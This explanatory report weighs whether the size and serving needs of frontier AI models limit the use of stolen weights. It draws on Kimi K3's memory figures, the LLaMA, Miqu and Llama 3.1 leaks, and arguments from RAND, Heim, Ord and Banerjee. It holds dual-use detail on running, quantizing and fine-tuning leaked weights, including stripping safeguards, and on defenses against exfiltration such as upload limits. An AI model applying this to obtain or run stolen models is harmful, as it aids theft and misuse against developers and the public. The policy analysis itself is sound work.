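# Whether the size and serving needs of frontier AI models limit the use of stolen weights

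## What a recipient needs to run a stolen model

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they encode its abilities. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can have trillions of weights, which its developer stores in a set of files called a checkpoint. Some developers publish the checkpoint for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their leading models, keep the weights secret and sell access to the models' answers.

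Someone who steals a model's secret weights may also pass them on to another state, a company, a criminal group or the public. These recipients would have the files but perhaps not the developer's engineers or machines. Opinions differ on how much this would hinder them from running or adapting the model. One view is that the size of the files, the unpublished design and the need for specialized software and hardware would keep stolen weights in few hands. Another is that free software has already removed most of the obstacle. Both views rest on claims about what a recipient needs before the model can produce any output.

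### The parts besides the weights

A recipient needs more than a checkpoint to run a model. A checkpoint consists of large tables of numbers, each with a name and a shape, and the recipient must also know in what order to multiply, add and compare them. That sequence of calculations is the model's architecture, which the developer of an open-weight model sets down in a configuration file and some program code. These are separate from the weight files, so a thief who copies only the weights may get neither, although the names and shapes of the tables are a strong hint to the architecture. News reports tend to confuse the weights with the code. For example, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper from about 1 October 2026, describes model weights as the exact parameters and the code that make a model work.

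The recipient also needs the tokenizer, a small program that converts text into the numbers a model computes with. It cuts the text into tokens, pieces of a few letters each, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. This must be the list the developer used in training, because any other numbering would scramble both the model's input and its output.

Models that hold conversations also expect a chat format, in which special tokens mark where the user's message starts, where the answer should begin, and which part of the output is a request to use an outside tool. The format is usually a short text template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead uses a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. A second piece of software has to sort the output back into reasoning, answer and tool requests.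 These details are small and simple, but a working model can look broken to somebody who has to guess them.

A recipient also needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and carries out the calculations. Few recipients would have to write one from scratch, because vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are free and support the architectures of many open-weight models. If the stolen model resembles one of those models, most of the necessary code already exists. Otherwise, someone must write a port, the additional code that lets an engine run an architecture it did not support.

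The remaining requirement is hardware with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to use them. The model's design greatly affects both needs, which is easiest to see by following a single token through the model.

### The path of one token

When a user asks K3 a question, the engine wraps the question in the chat format, turns it into tokens and looks up a list of several thousand numbers that represents each token. It then sends these lists through the model's layers in sequence, and each layer alters them a little. The lists pass through 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers, according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, a technical account from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang.

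An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, which lets the model connect a pronoun in the last sentence with a name in the first. Recomputing everything about those tokens each time would be very slow, so the engine stores the intermediate results in the KV cache, which needs memory in addition to that used by the weights.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its expert layers contain nearly all of its parameters. Each of these layers has 896 small blocks of parameters, called experts, in place of the one big block an older design would have. A router, which is a small table of weights, scores all 896 against the current list of numbers. The engine runs the 16 experts that score highest, combines their results and goes on to the next layer.

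After the last layer, one more table converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine then picks one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. It adds this token, often less than a word, to the text and starts again at the first layer. A one-page answer takes several hundred of these passes.

Each token thus passes through 92 times 16, or 1,472, of the model's 82,432 experts. A recipient cannot keep only those 1,472, because the router chooses again for every token at every layer, and each choice depends on the previous layer's output, so the list cannot be known in advance. Even a short conversation uses many of the experts. If the router's choices were even and independent, the share of a layer's experts still unused after *n* tokens would be (1 − 16/896)ⁿ, which is 17 percent after 100 tokens and about 1 percent after 250, roughly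 the length of a long paragraph. Real choices are less even, since a text about chemistry uses some experts more than others, but K3's design includes a balancing method that counteracts heavy reliance on a few experts.

A model's total parameters are all the numbers that the machine must store, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters. Figures from the engine developers give a minimum for the active count. LMSYS puts the attention weights at about 72 GB, which at 16 bits per number is 36 billion parameters, and every token uses all of them. Of the remaining 2.76 trillion or so, a token uses 16 parts in 896, which is 49 billion. The sum is about 85 billion, or 3 percent of the total, and the true figure should be somewhat higher because every token also uses a few smaller parts of the model.

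Storing such a model is much harder for the recipient than doing the calculations to run it, and even the speed of the answers depends mainly on memory. To produce one token for one user, the machine has to read the active weights, which take up around 100 GB on the same figures. A machine that reads 1 TB per second from its memory can therefore produce at most about ten tokens per second, however fast its processors are. On data-centre chips, by contrast, LMSYS found that with a single user the time went mostly on starting hundreds of tiny operations and waiting for them, rather than on arithmetic. Its first working version, before any tuning, still produced 44 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read.

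### How much memory

The memory that a model takes follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + KV cache

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers have traditionally stored each parameter in 16 bits, and K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would then take up 5.6 TB. Quantization reduces this size by storing each weight in fewer bits, but it can make the model less accurate. Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward and released it in that form, so the first term of the formula is 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.4 TB.

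The actual download is bigger, about 1.56 TB in 96 files according to a user discussion on Moonshot AI's download page. Two things account for most of the 160 GB difference. First, some of K3's parameters are stored at more than 4 bits. The attention weights appear to be at 16 bits, which adds about 54 GB. Second, the 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores a shared 8-bit scale factor with every block of 32 numbers, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits. The extra 0.25 bits add 86 GB over 2.76 trillion parameters. The remaining 20 GB is within the rounding of "2.8 trillion", and other parts of the model stored at higher precision may explain some of it.

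In the same discussion, the operator of a hardware guide at first insisted that K3's weights were 16-bit numbers and that eight chips with 80 GB each could hold a compressed 4-bit version. Another user replied that 640 GB cannot hold 1.54 TB, and that comparing the file size with the number of parameters showed that the weights were already 4-bit. (1.56 TB times eight bits per byte, divided by 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 4.5 bits per parameter.) The operator then corrected the guide. A recipient of stolen weights can likewise tell from the file size, without documentation, how much memory the model needs in the form it arrived in, apart from the KV cache.

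How much memory the cache adds depends on how many people use the model and how long their conversations are. K3 has 24 ordinary attention layers, which together need about 27 KB for each token of the conversation so far. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, which takes about 54 MB per conversation on each chip when eight chips share the work. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes up about a third of a gigabyte per chip, compared with nearly 200 GB for the weights. At K3's maximum of a million tokens, the part of the cache that grows reaches 27 GB, and the simplest way of splitting the model puts a full copy of that part on every chip. The hardware guide's rule of thumb, which is to allow a quarter more memory than the weights need, is far too much for one person with short questions and may be too little for a company with thousands of customers. This margin matters because,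 according to vLLM, K3 can "barely fit" in a single DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight large data-centre chips.

### Kimi K3 as a stand-in for closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can do this arithmetic for their leading models, because the companies publish neither the files nor the parameter counts. Any judgment about stolen frontier weights must therefore rely on a substitute, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best one so far. Moonshot already offered K3 as a chatbot when *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported on it on 17 July 2026. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

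K3 is worth taking seriously as a stand-in for a stolen closed model, first because of its size. LMSYS calls it the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, had about one trillion. The second reason is that its architecture was new. K2.5 was closely related to models that SGLang could already run, so most of the existing code worked for it. K3 had unconventional attention, experts and links between layers, and the SGLang developers had to rebuild a good deal of the code. A recipient's engineers would face similar work with a closed model of unfamiliar design. It is less certain how close K3 comes to the closed models in ability. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from the week after K3's release, judged that K3 still lagged the American frontier. The models ahead of it may also be larger.

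K3 is a poor stand-in for a stolen model in one respect, because its developer wanted outsiders to run it. Moonshot published the design, released fast code for the new attention layers and worked with LMSYS and Nvidia in advance. The vLLM team was able to describe its own preparations a week before the release. Both engines ran K3 on the day the weights came out, but they had help that a recipient of stolen weights would not get. Moonshot also chose the 4-bit format "for broad hardware compatibility". A company that runs its model only on its own machines doesn't need that compatibility and may keep its weights in a format that suits only those machines.

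K3 is therefore good evidence on memory and speed, which depend on the numbers in the files and not on anyone's cooperation. It gives only a lower bound on the time a port takes.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

Alper writes that few cases are known in which malicious actors have stolen model weights, and names none. The report covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get their weights, and warned that a successful theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

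In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to a summary from Senator Banks's office (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that one question concerned the number of Chinese nationals with privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and that answers were due by 20 May.

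The short list of cases does not prove that thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Congress is asking about thefts because it does not know how common they are.

Much of what officials call theft is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described it as "stealing" after K3 appeared, Transformer reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But a company that distils chooses its own model's architecture and runs the model on machines it already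 has, so it faces none of the difficulties that a stolen checkpoint would present. Reports of distillation are therefore not evidence of how severe those difficulties are.

The closest recent case to a theft of weights occurred at Fireworks AI, which hosts open models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* says the intruders compromised some customers' model weights, while TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks' own notice, which refers to "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. That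 could mean unfinished training runs or files that the thieves only partly copied, and a checkpoint with missing layers is of little use. Because Fireworks specializes in open models, the architectures were presumably public, so even if the copies were complete, the case would be weak evidence about running a stolen model whose design is secret.

The attackers were mainly after paid access to AI models. Fireworks places the breaches in a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's account and use or resell the access. Google's security researchers, whom Greig cites, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before the access was cut off. A criminal who steals an account this way can use a model that is already running on someone else's chips, and does not need the checkpoint.

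## The case that size and serving needs keep stolen weights in few hands

Someone who receives stolen weights has to find the chips, software and money to run them, unlike a criminal who hijacks a company's AI account. Some writers on AI policy think this will keep out many would-be users. Others assume it won't. For example, *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, takes for granted that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost".

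The argument that stolen weights are hard to use combines three claims: the files are too large for ordinary machines, the software that runs them is private, and useful work takes so much computing that only states and large firms could do it. These claims need separate treatment because the obstacles they describe would stop different people, and not all the claims have the same supporters.

### Files too large for ordinary machines

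A laptop with 32 GB of memory could hold about 2 percent of Kimi K3. More generally, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by AI chip and policy researcher Lennart Heim, Girish Sastry and others, argues that frontier models are too large to run efficiently at large scale on consumer hardware, and that a model in high demand needs thousands of AI chips in specialized data centres.

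That claim depends heavily on the words "efficiently" and "at large scale". In footnotes, Heim and his co-authors estimate that a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and they accept that many individuals can download and run a model once its weights are public. K3 needs only eight of the largest current chips. Most households could not obtain that many, but a medium-sized company could, so file size alone keeps out individuals rather than organizations.

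Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about business in a July 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post transcribed. When asked whether free open-weight models could take Anthropic's customers, he replied that somebody still has to host such a model in the cloud and make it fast: "These are big models, they're hard to do inference on." He was talking about customers who need quick, reliable answers all day. Running a model is much easier for someone who wants only a few answers and can wait for them.

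Large size may also make the spread of stolen weights easier to control by law. The NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications policy, discussed this in a report on open weights that an executive order of October 2023 had called for. It considers a model's size and use important in judging whether takedown requests can limit the spread of weights, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The companies that run these centres can be identified and contacted, and they have lawyers and a business to protect. But the NTIA notes in the same chapter that people who have downloaded weights can share them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator, and that a developer cannot take them back. A takedown request could therefore stop a company from running the model while other people continued to share the files.

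Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes a separate argument about size, which concerns the theft itself. It suggests that a developer could cap the data leaving its servers so that even an intruder with full control of them could not send out a file as large as a checkpoint. The cap would not hinder recipients after a successful theft. A 1.56 TB file fits on a 2 TB drive, and a 100-megabit home connection can download it in about 35 hours. Its size becomes a problem for recipients only when they try to load the model into memory.

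### Private software

None of these writers argues the software claim at length, but the example of K3 suggests its strongest form. Porting K3 took SGLang's developers a good deal of work even with Moonshot's help, and a recipient of a stolen closed model would have no such help. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025, Heim said that OpenAI had not released its architectures since GPT-4, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also stopped publishing many detailed papers on theirs.

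The developer's software also keeps improving after the theft. Amodei said in the podcast interview that Anthropic regularly finds improvements that make its models around 50 percent more efficient, and that work on inference had only begun. If each improvement lets a chip produce 50 percent more answers, three of them would multiply its output by about 3.4 (1.5³). A recipient would get none of these improvements with the weights, and its costs would become higher than the developer's unless its own engineers or the free engines kept up.

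People sympathetic to other parts of the case doubt this one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee says that stolen weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model. He adds that a thief who can get the weights has probably also taken many of the company's algorithmic secrets.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim compared AI with chipmaking, where a company that steals the blueprints of an advanced machine still lacks what technicians learn by working beside experienced colleagues. He thought such unwritten knowledge might matter less in AI, a younger field, and joked that people could learn about unpublished architectures at the right parties in San Francisco. Lacking the developer's private software would surely slow a recipient down, but neither man treats this as a lasting barrier.

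### The computing that useful work takes

The third claim has the most support. Heim has long stressed that people can copy files but not chips. In a podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that a server can run only so many copies of a model at once. He told ChinaTalk that a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. He said that ten times the computing power also means ten times as many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working for the country.

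American policy partly reflects this idea. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes US chip export controls as intended at least in part to prevent misuse of advanced models, and quotes officials' concern about "both AI training and inference at scale". In an August 2026 post, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing (Fortune, 2026). He added that open weights help only somewhat, since they shift power towards whoever has the most chips (post reproduced in The Code). If that is true of weights that anyone may download, it should also be true of stolen ones.

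In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues that stolen weights would be expensive to use if models needed much more computing for each answer. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had already shown that more computing per answer could produce better answers. Ord considers a scenario in which the computing used to train models levels off at about the amount used for GPT-4, while the computing used for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for every answer. If the thief used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models, Ord argues, the answers would make up "the lion's share" of the total cost.

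This is easy to write down. Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of one answer and N the number of answers the thief wants. An honest developer pays T + N × c, and the thief pays only N × c, so

share of the cost that theft saves = T ÷ (T + N × c)

Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. For a service that gives a billion answers, stealing the weights saves 91 percent of the combined cost of training and answering. If each answer costs a dollar, it saves 9 percent. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also falls about fourfold each year, on the estimate Ord uses, so the $100 million would shrink to roughly $6 million in two years.

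A recipient could save money by limiting how long the model reasons before answering, but the answers would be worse. Ord offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computing per answer improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training. By that rule, a recipient who used a hundredth of the developer's computing per answer would get the performance of a model with about 25 times less training. The loss would be greatest in mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, because extra computing helps most with those. Alternatively, the recipient could match the developer's computing per answer and lose no quality, but ask only a hundredth as many questions.

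Ord later narrowed his conclusion. His first version had a section on how inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he writes that it would do so "somewhat", and adds that a thief who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, can afford them. Ten thousand answers at a dollar each cost $10,000, so by the same formula theft saves more than 99.9 percent of the cost of having such a model. Ord thinks some risks of misuse might rise, because more models could reach a dangerous level of performance if somebody spent enough on each question.

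Ord's argument also depends on where developers spend their computing. They can use a model's long reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which then gives better answers without the extra time. This would put much of the benefit back into the weights, where a thief could take it, and Ord discusses the possibility at length. The assumption that the computing used for training levels off also looks doubtful, because Moonshot went from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in a single generation, and larger models usually take more computing to train.

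### Competing with the developer on price

Banerjee applies the same reasoning to a thief who wants to sell access to the stolen model. A large developer can keep its chips busy around the clock and spread its fixed costs over millions of customers. Russia, his example, has too few chips and too small a business to match OpenAI's prices, so he expects that it would make no money from a public service. He allows one exception, a stolen model that was not yet on sale and offered better value than any model already on the market. Even then he expects the developer to release its best model and win on price, though he concedes in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy might slow it down.

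This is convincing for customers who could just as well buy from the developer, but some could not. A developer will not sell a criminal a version without safeguards, so the criminal might pay much more for one than OpenAI charges for the standard version. A developer that had held back a model because it was dangerous might also be unwilling to release it just to undercut a thief.

Banerjee also has doubts about selling the weights themselves. He thinks other states might pay $100 million or more, but says the weights may be worth less because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer would have the same trouble running a profitable service as the thief, and the weights teach a buyer little about how to build the next model. He also assumes that only countries racing to build human-level AI would buy.

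A low resale price would make theft less attractive, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the weights in few hands. The thief can make another copy for almost nothing, so a low price could just as well mean more buyers. The need for secrecy may restrain a state more than price does. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish stolen weights or offer the model openly, because getting caught would damage its diplomatic relations and the developer could easily prove the theft. For example, the developer could have trained the model to react to a secret passphrase.

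Banerjee thinks stolen weights still have uses. A buyer could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, or use an unreleased model for its own AI research. Neither use requires paying customers. He imagines a future model that makes such research five times faster and lets a lagging country overtake the leader.

### The strong version and the moderate one

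None of these writers defends the strong version of this view, that recipients cannot use stolen weights at all. Heim, whose work gives the fullest account of computing as a limit, called stealing weights "a shortcut" in the ChinaTalk interview, because training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Amodei's remarks about hosting come closest to the strong version, but he does not apply them to misuse. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, he wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones, partly because nobody can withdraw them. He would have less reason to worry if the size of open-weight models kept attackers from using them.

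In the moderate version of this case, small actors stay out, while large ones lose time or have to work on a smaller scale. Heim's writing supports the point about scale. The NTIA's remark supports the idea that users of large models depend on companies the law can reach, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that heavy computing needs may push users into the cloud, where providers could have to check who their customers are. Ord and Banerjee make the narrower claim that they think stolen weights are worth less to someone who wants to run a large service, and both accept that serious misuse is still possible.

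The strong version holds only if every recipient fails, since one that succeeded could share its software or sell answers to the rest. States and large firms already have the machines. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was running K3 for the public before it released the weights. Size and computing costs therefore cannot stop these recipients from running a model of that class, so the strong version would have to rest on the claim about private software, which Banerjee and Heim both doubt. It would be true only if even well-funded engineers who had the weights could not reconstruct a closed model's design.

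The moderate version assumes less, but it still fails if someone can compress the model enough to run it well on cheap machines, or if those who can run the model rent it out to those who cannot. It also fails if small groups can do the harm they want with only a few of the model's answers, since they can afford that many. Cloud companies would also have to notice a customer who is running stolen weights, but Heim told Wiblin that a provider learns little beyond how many chips a customer uses and for how long. He was thinking of a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, while a model like K3 runs on eight.

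Finally, the argument requires that the cost of running a model not fall too quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown find in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and algorithms let more actors train a model of a given ability over time, and also raise the performance within reach. They study training, but cheaper computing also lowers the cost of running a stolen model. The delay before small actors could afford to run the model would protect the developer or the public only if the model lost its value in that time.

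## The case that open tools remove the obstacle, from the LLaMA leak on

About a week after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, a developer released a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop. LLaMA is the best-documented leak of a language model, and it is the main evidence for the view that free software has already removed most of the difficulty of running stolen weights.

### The LLaMA leak

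Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quotes Meta's claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

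Somebody posted LLaMA's weights as a torrent on the forum 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, or on the evening of Thursday 2 March, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests.

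These did little to stop the spread. An independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn told The Verge on 6 March that downloading the torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours, but that the leaker had accidentally left Meta's download link among the files. He used the link and told everyone about it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later he had copied all the models to a hosting service with free downloads. He assumed thousands of people got them there.

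Size was a problem at first. Analytics India Magazine reports that even the smallest model needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, more than a home graphics card had. Over the first weekend, users compressed it with an existing software library until it ran on a single RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. Someone else ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words per second, and 4chan users wrote a step-by-step guide. By 6 March, according to shawwn, the largest model ran on one A100, a data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. That must have been a compressed copy, because 65 billion parameters take up 130 GB at 16 bits and an A100 holds at most 80 GB.

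On 10 March a Bulgarian developer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model working on his own MacBook that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. On 12 March somebody ran the smaller model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, and on 13 March it ran on a Pixel 6 phone. Both devices were too slow for normal use. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token, so a one-page answer of 500 tokens would have taken well over an hour.

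Some later histories get the order of events wrong. Manson's *LLaMA Timeline* reproduces a chronology from a leaked Google memo that dates Gerganov's program to 18 March, after LLaMA had run on a Raspberry Pi and the first fine-tuned versions had appeared. The program's files and Willison's notes from the time date it to 10 March.

### How llama.cpp worked

When Gerganov began llama.cpp, he had already written whisper.cpp, a similar program for OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In the notes for the first version of llama.cpp (2023), he wrote that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had no idea if it worked correctly. It could run only the 7-billion-parameter model, whose text typically got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens, and he was not sure he had got the tokenizer right.

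Most people ran language models with large Python frameworks on Nvidia graphics chips. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in plain C and C++ without dependencies on other software, so that people could adapt it to almost any machine with a C++ compiler. It also did all its calculations on the computer's main processor, which avoided the graphics memory limit that had troubled users on the first weekend. A computer usually has more main memory than graphics memory, and main memory is cheaper to add.

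The program also stored the weights in 4 bits each. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, Willison's notes on his first attempts, records that this cut the smallest model from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. The smaller file also made the model faster. LLaMA is not a mixture of experts, so the machine must read all the weights for every token. Gerganov's test run took 55 milliseconds per token, or 18 tokens per second, so his laptop was reading roughly 75 GB of weights per second. At the same memory speed, the original 13 GB file would have produced fewer than six tokens per second. Gerganov said he did not yet know how much the compression harmed text quality.

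At first, each user had to convert Meta's files with a set of scripts, and the larger models came in several pieces that needed separate treatment. A common file format later made most of this unnecessary. *GGUF, the long way around* (Willison, 2024) explains that llama.cpp introduced a format called GGML, which puts the weights and the data describing them in one file, and that its successor, GGUF, fixed some design flaws. One skilled person can now convert and compress a model, and everyone else can download the finished file. If several people share stolen weights, only one of them needs to know how to convert them.

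llama.cpp has long since stopped being one evening's work. By 2025 llama.cpp supported many kinds of processor and could store weights in anything from 1.5 to 8 bits. In 2026 the company behind it, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, a move that Willison (2026) covered because of the program's influence on running models at home. Someone who receives stolen weights today therefore starts with far better tools than LLaMA's first users had.

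### Fine-tuning for a few hundred dollars

People could run LLaMA on a laptop, but the model could only continue a text and did not work as a chatbot. Willison could not find a way to make it summarize a text. OpenAI had taught its models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on selected examples.

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford group did the same for LLaMA. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group paid OpenAI less than $500 to have its text-davinci-003 model write 52,000 instructions and answers. The group then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost less than $100 to rent. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times.

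The result is less impressive than it looks. The five student authors judged it themselves, they compared single answers to everyday requests such as writing an email, and Alpaca often made up facts. A model trained on another model's answers can also copy their style without gaining the same knowledge. Still, the group published its recipe and data, so people with the weights from the torrent could repeat the work. According to Manson's chronology, a developer called Eric Wang soon made the work cheaper with software that trained a small set of additional weights instead of changing the whole model. Training took hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming card, and people could share the additional weights without the original ones.

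A stolen chat model would already follow instructions, so its recipient would not need to repeat the Stanford group's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would still be useful for removing the model's refusals or adapting it to a particular task. It would cost much more for a model like Kimi K3, because even Wang's method requires a machine that can hold the whole model while training the additions.

The Stanford group made Alpaca for less than $600. It also put the model online for the public to try, but soon took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

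### Three other leaks

In 2022 the image model of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and illustration tools, leaked. It was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public. In a blog post that October, NovelAI said it had changed both the architecture and the training, for example by taking the encoded text from a different layer of the part that reads the user's request. These changes did not stop people from using the leaked model. It "was passed all around the internet", Analytics India Magazine reports, and people used it to make images that NovelAI had reserved for paying customers. This is the only one of the leaks where the developer had altered a public design, but the changes were modest and most of the existing Stable Diffusion code would still have applied.

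Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model came from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that within days, in tests by outsiders, the model matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model on most tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

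Miqu was easy for its recipients to use. Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2, whose design was public, and the post on Hugging Face specified the chat format. The leaked copy was already compressed by quantization, so recipients didn't have to do that themselves. Another user soon published what VentureBeat's source called an "unquantized version". Since only the quantized weights had leaked, this version presumably stored the same values in a higher-precision format. That cannot restore the accuracy lost in quantization, but it gives people who want to fine-tune the model a file that works with more of their tools.

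The much larger Llama 3.1 405B leaked in July 2024, a day before Meta planned to release it. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives the size as about 764 GB, while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives almost 820 GB. These are probably the same size, because 764 GB in the binary units that many programs use equals about 820 billion bytes. At the speed of about 14 MB per second that Wallstreetcn mentions, the file would take just over 16 hours to download.

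This model was as easy to get as LLaMA but harder to run. Wallstreetcn, a financial news site republishing a technology blog, thought only companies and government departments would be able to use it, and relayed the view that even a 5-bit version would be too big for consumer graphics cards. The claim about size is right, since 405 billion parameters at 5 bits take up about 253 GB. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (Willison, 2024) notes that Meta's official release included an 8-bit version that fits in a single server. That release came so soon after the leak that we cannot tell how long recipients would have needed without Meta's help. The leak does fit the moderate version of the opposing case, in which size stops individuals but not organizations from running the model.

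### RAND's view

The American research organization RAND makes the most direct claim about what a thief could do. In a report on how AI companies can protect their weights, RAND (2024) writes that stealing them would give an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". It lists only two things the attacker would still need: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture.

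RAND considers both the computing power and the architecture needed to run stolen weights to be within an attacker's reach. It puts the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees have to know it, it is small enough for one engineer to remember, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND notes that frontier models can take up terabytes, but thinks this mainly makes them harder to steal unnoticed.

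The report cites LLaMA and Miqu as cases in which a leading model may have leaked permanently. It does not use them to show that recipients could run a much larger model, and its claim about abuse depends on the two requirements. Lennart Heim also focuses on computing power when he argues that chips limit what a thief can do, and RAND thanks him among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of an obstacle computing power is.

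RAND's price is plausible for a company that keeps its chips busy with many customers, but someone working alone would pay much more. Suppose a server that can hold K3 costs $50 an hour to rent and produces 44 tokens per second for one user, the speed that LMSYS measured with its first working version. That comes to 32 cents per thousand tokens, more than 60 times RAND's figure, or about $320 for a million tokens (about 750,000 words). Someone with stolen weights could still afford the few answers that Ord had in mind, so RAND's conclusion holds for small-scale misuse, provided that they can get the model to run.

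### How far LLaMA resembles a stolen frontier model

LLaMA's users had much more than the weights. The download included the tokenizer and a settings file, which was 101 bytes for the 13-billion-parameter model, and Meta had published the code. Because of that code, shawwn told The Verge, a person needed very little expertise to get from the torrent to generated text.

Even so, many people got bad results. According to shawwn, the consensus on Twitter for several days was that LLaMA was a poor model. He blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of each token too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing them, he thought LLaMA came very close to GPT-3. Someone who received a stolen closed model might have to guess these settings as well as the chat format.

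A secret architecture would cause more trouble than bad settings. Gerganov could write his program in an evening because he knew what calculations it had to perform and could reuse his earlier work. NovelAI's and Mistral's models were also based on public designs. None of these leaks shows whether outsiders can run a model after working out its design themselves, which they may have to do to meet RAND's second requirement.

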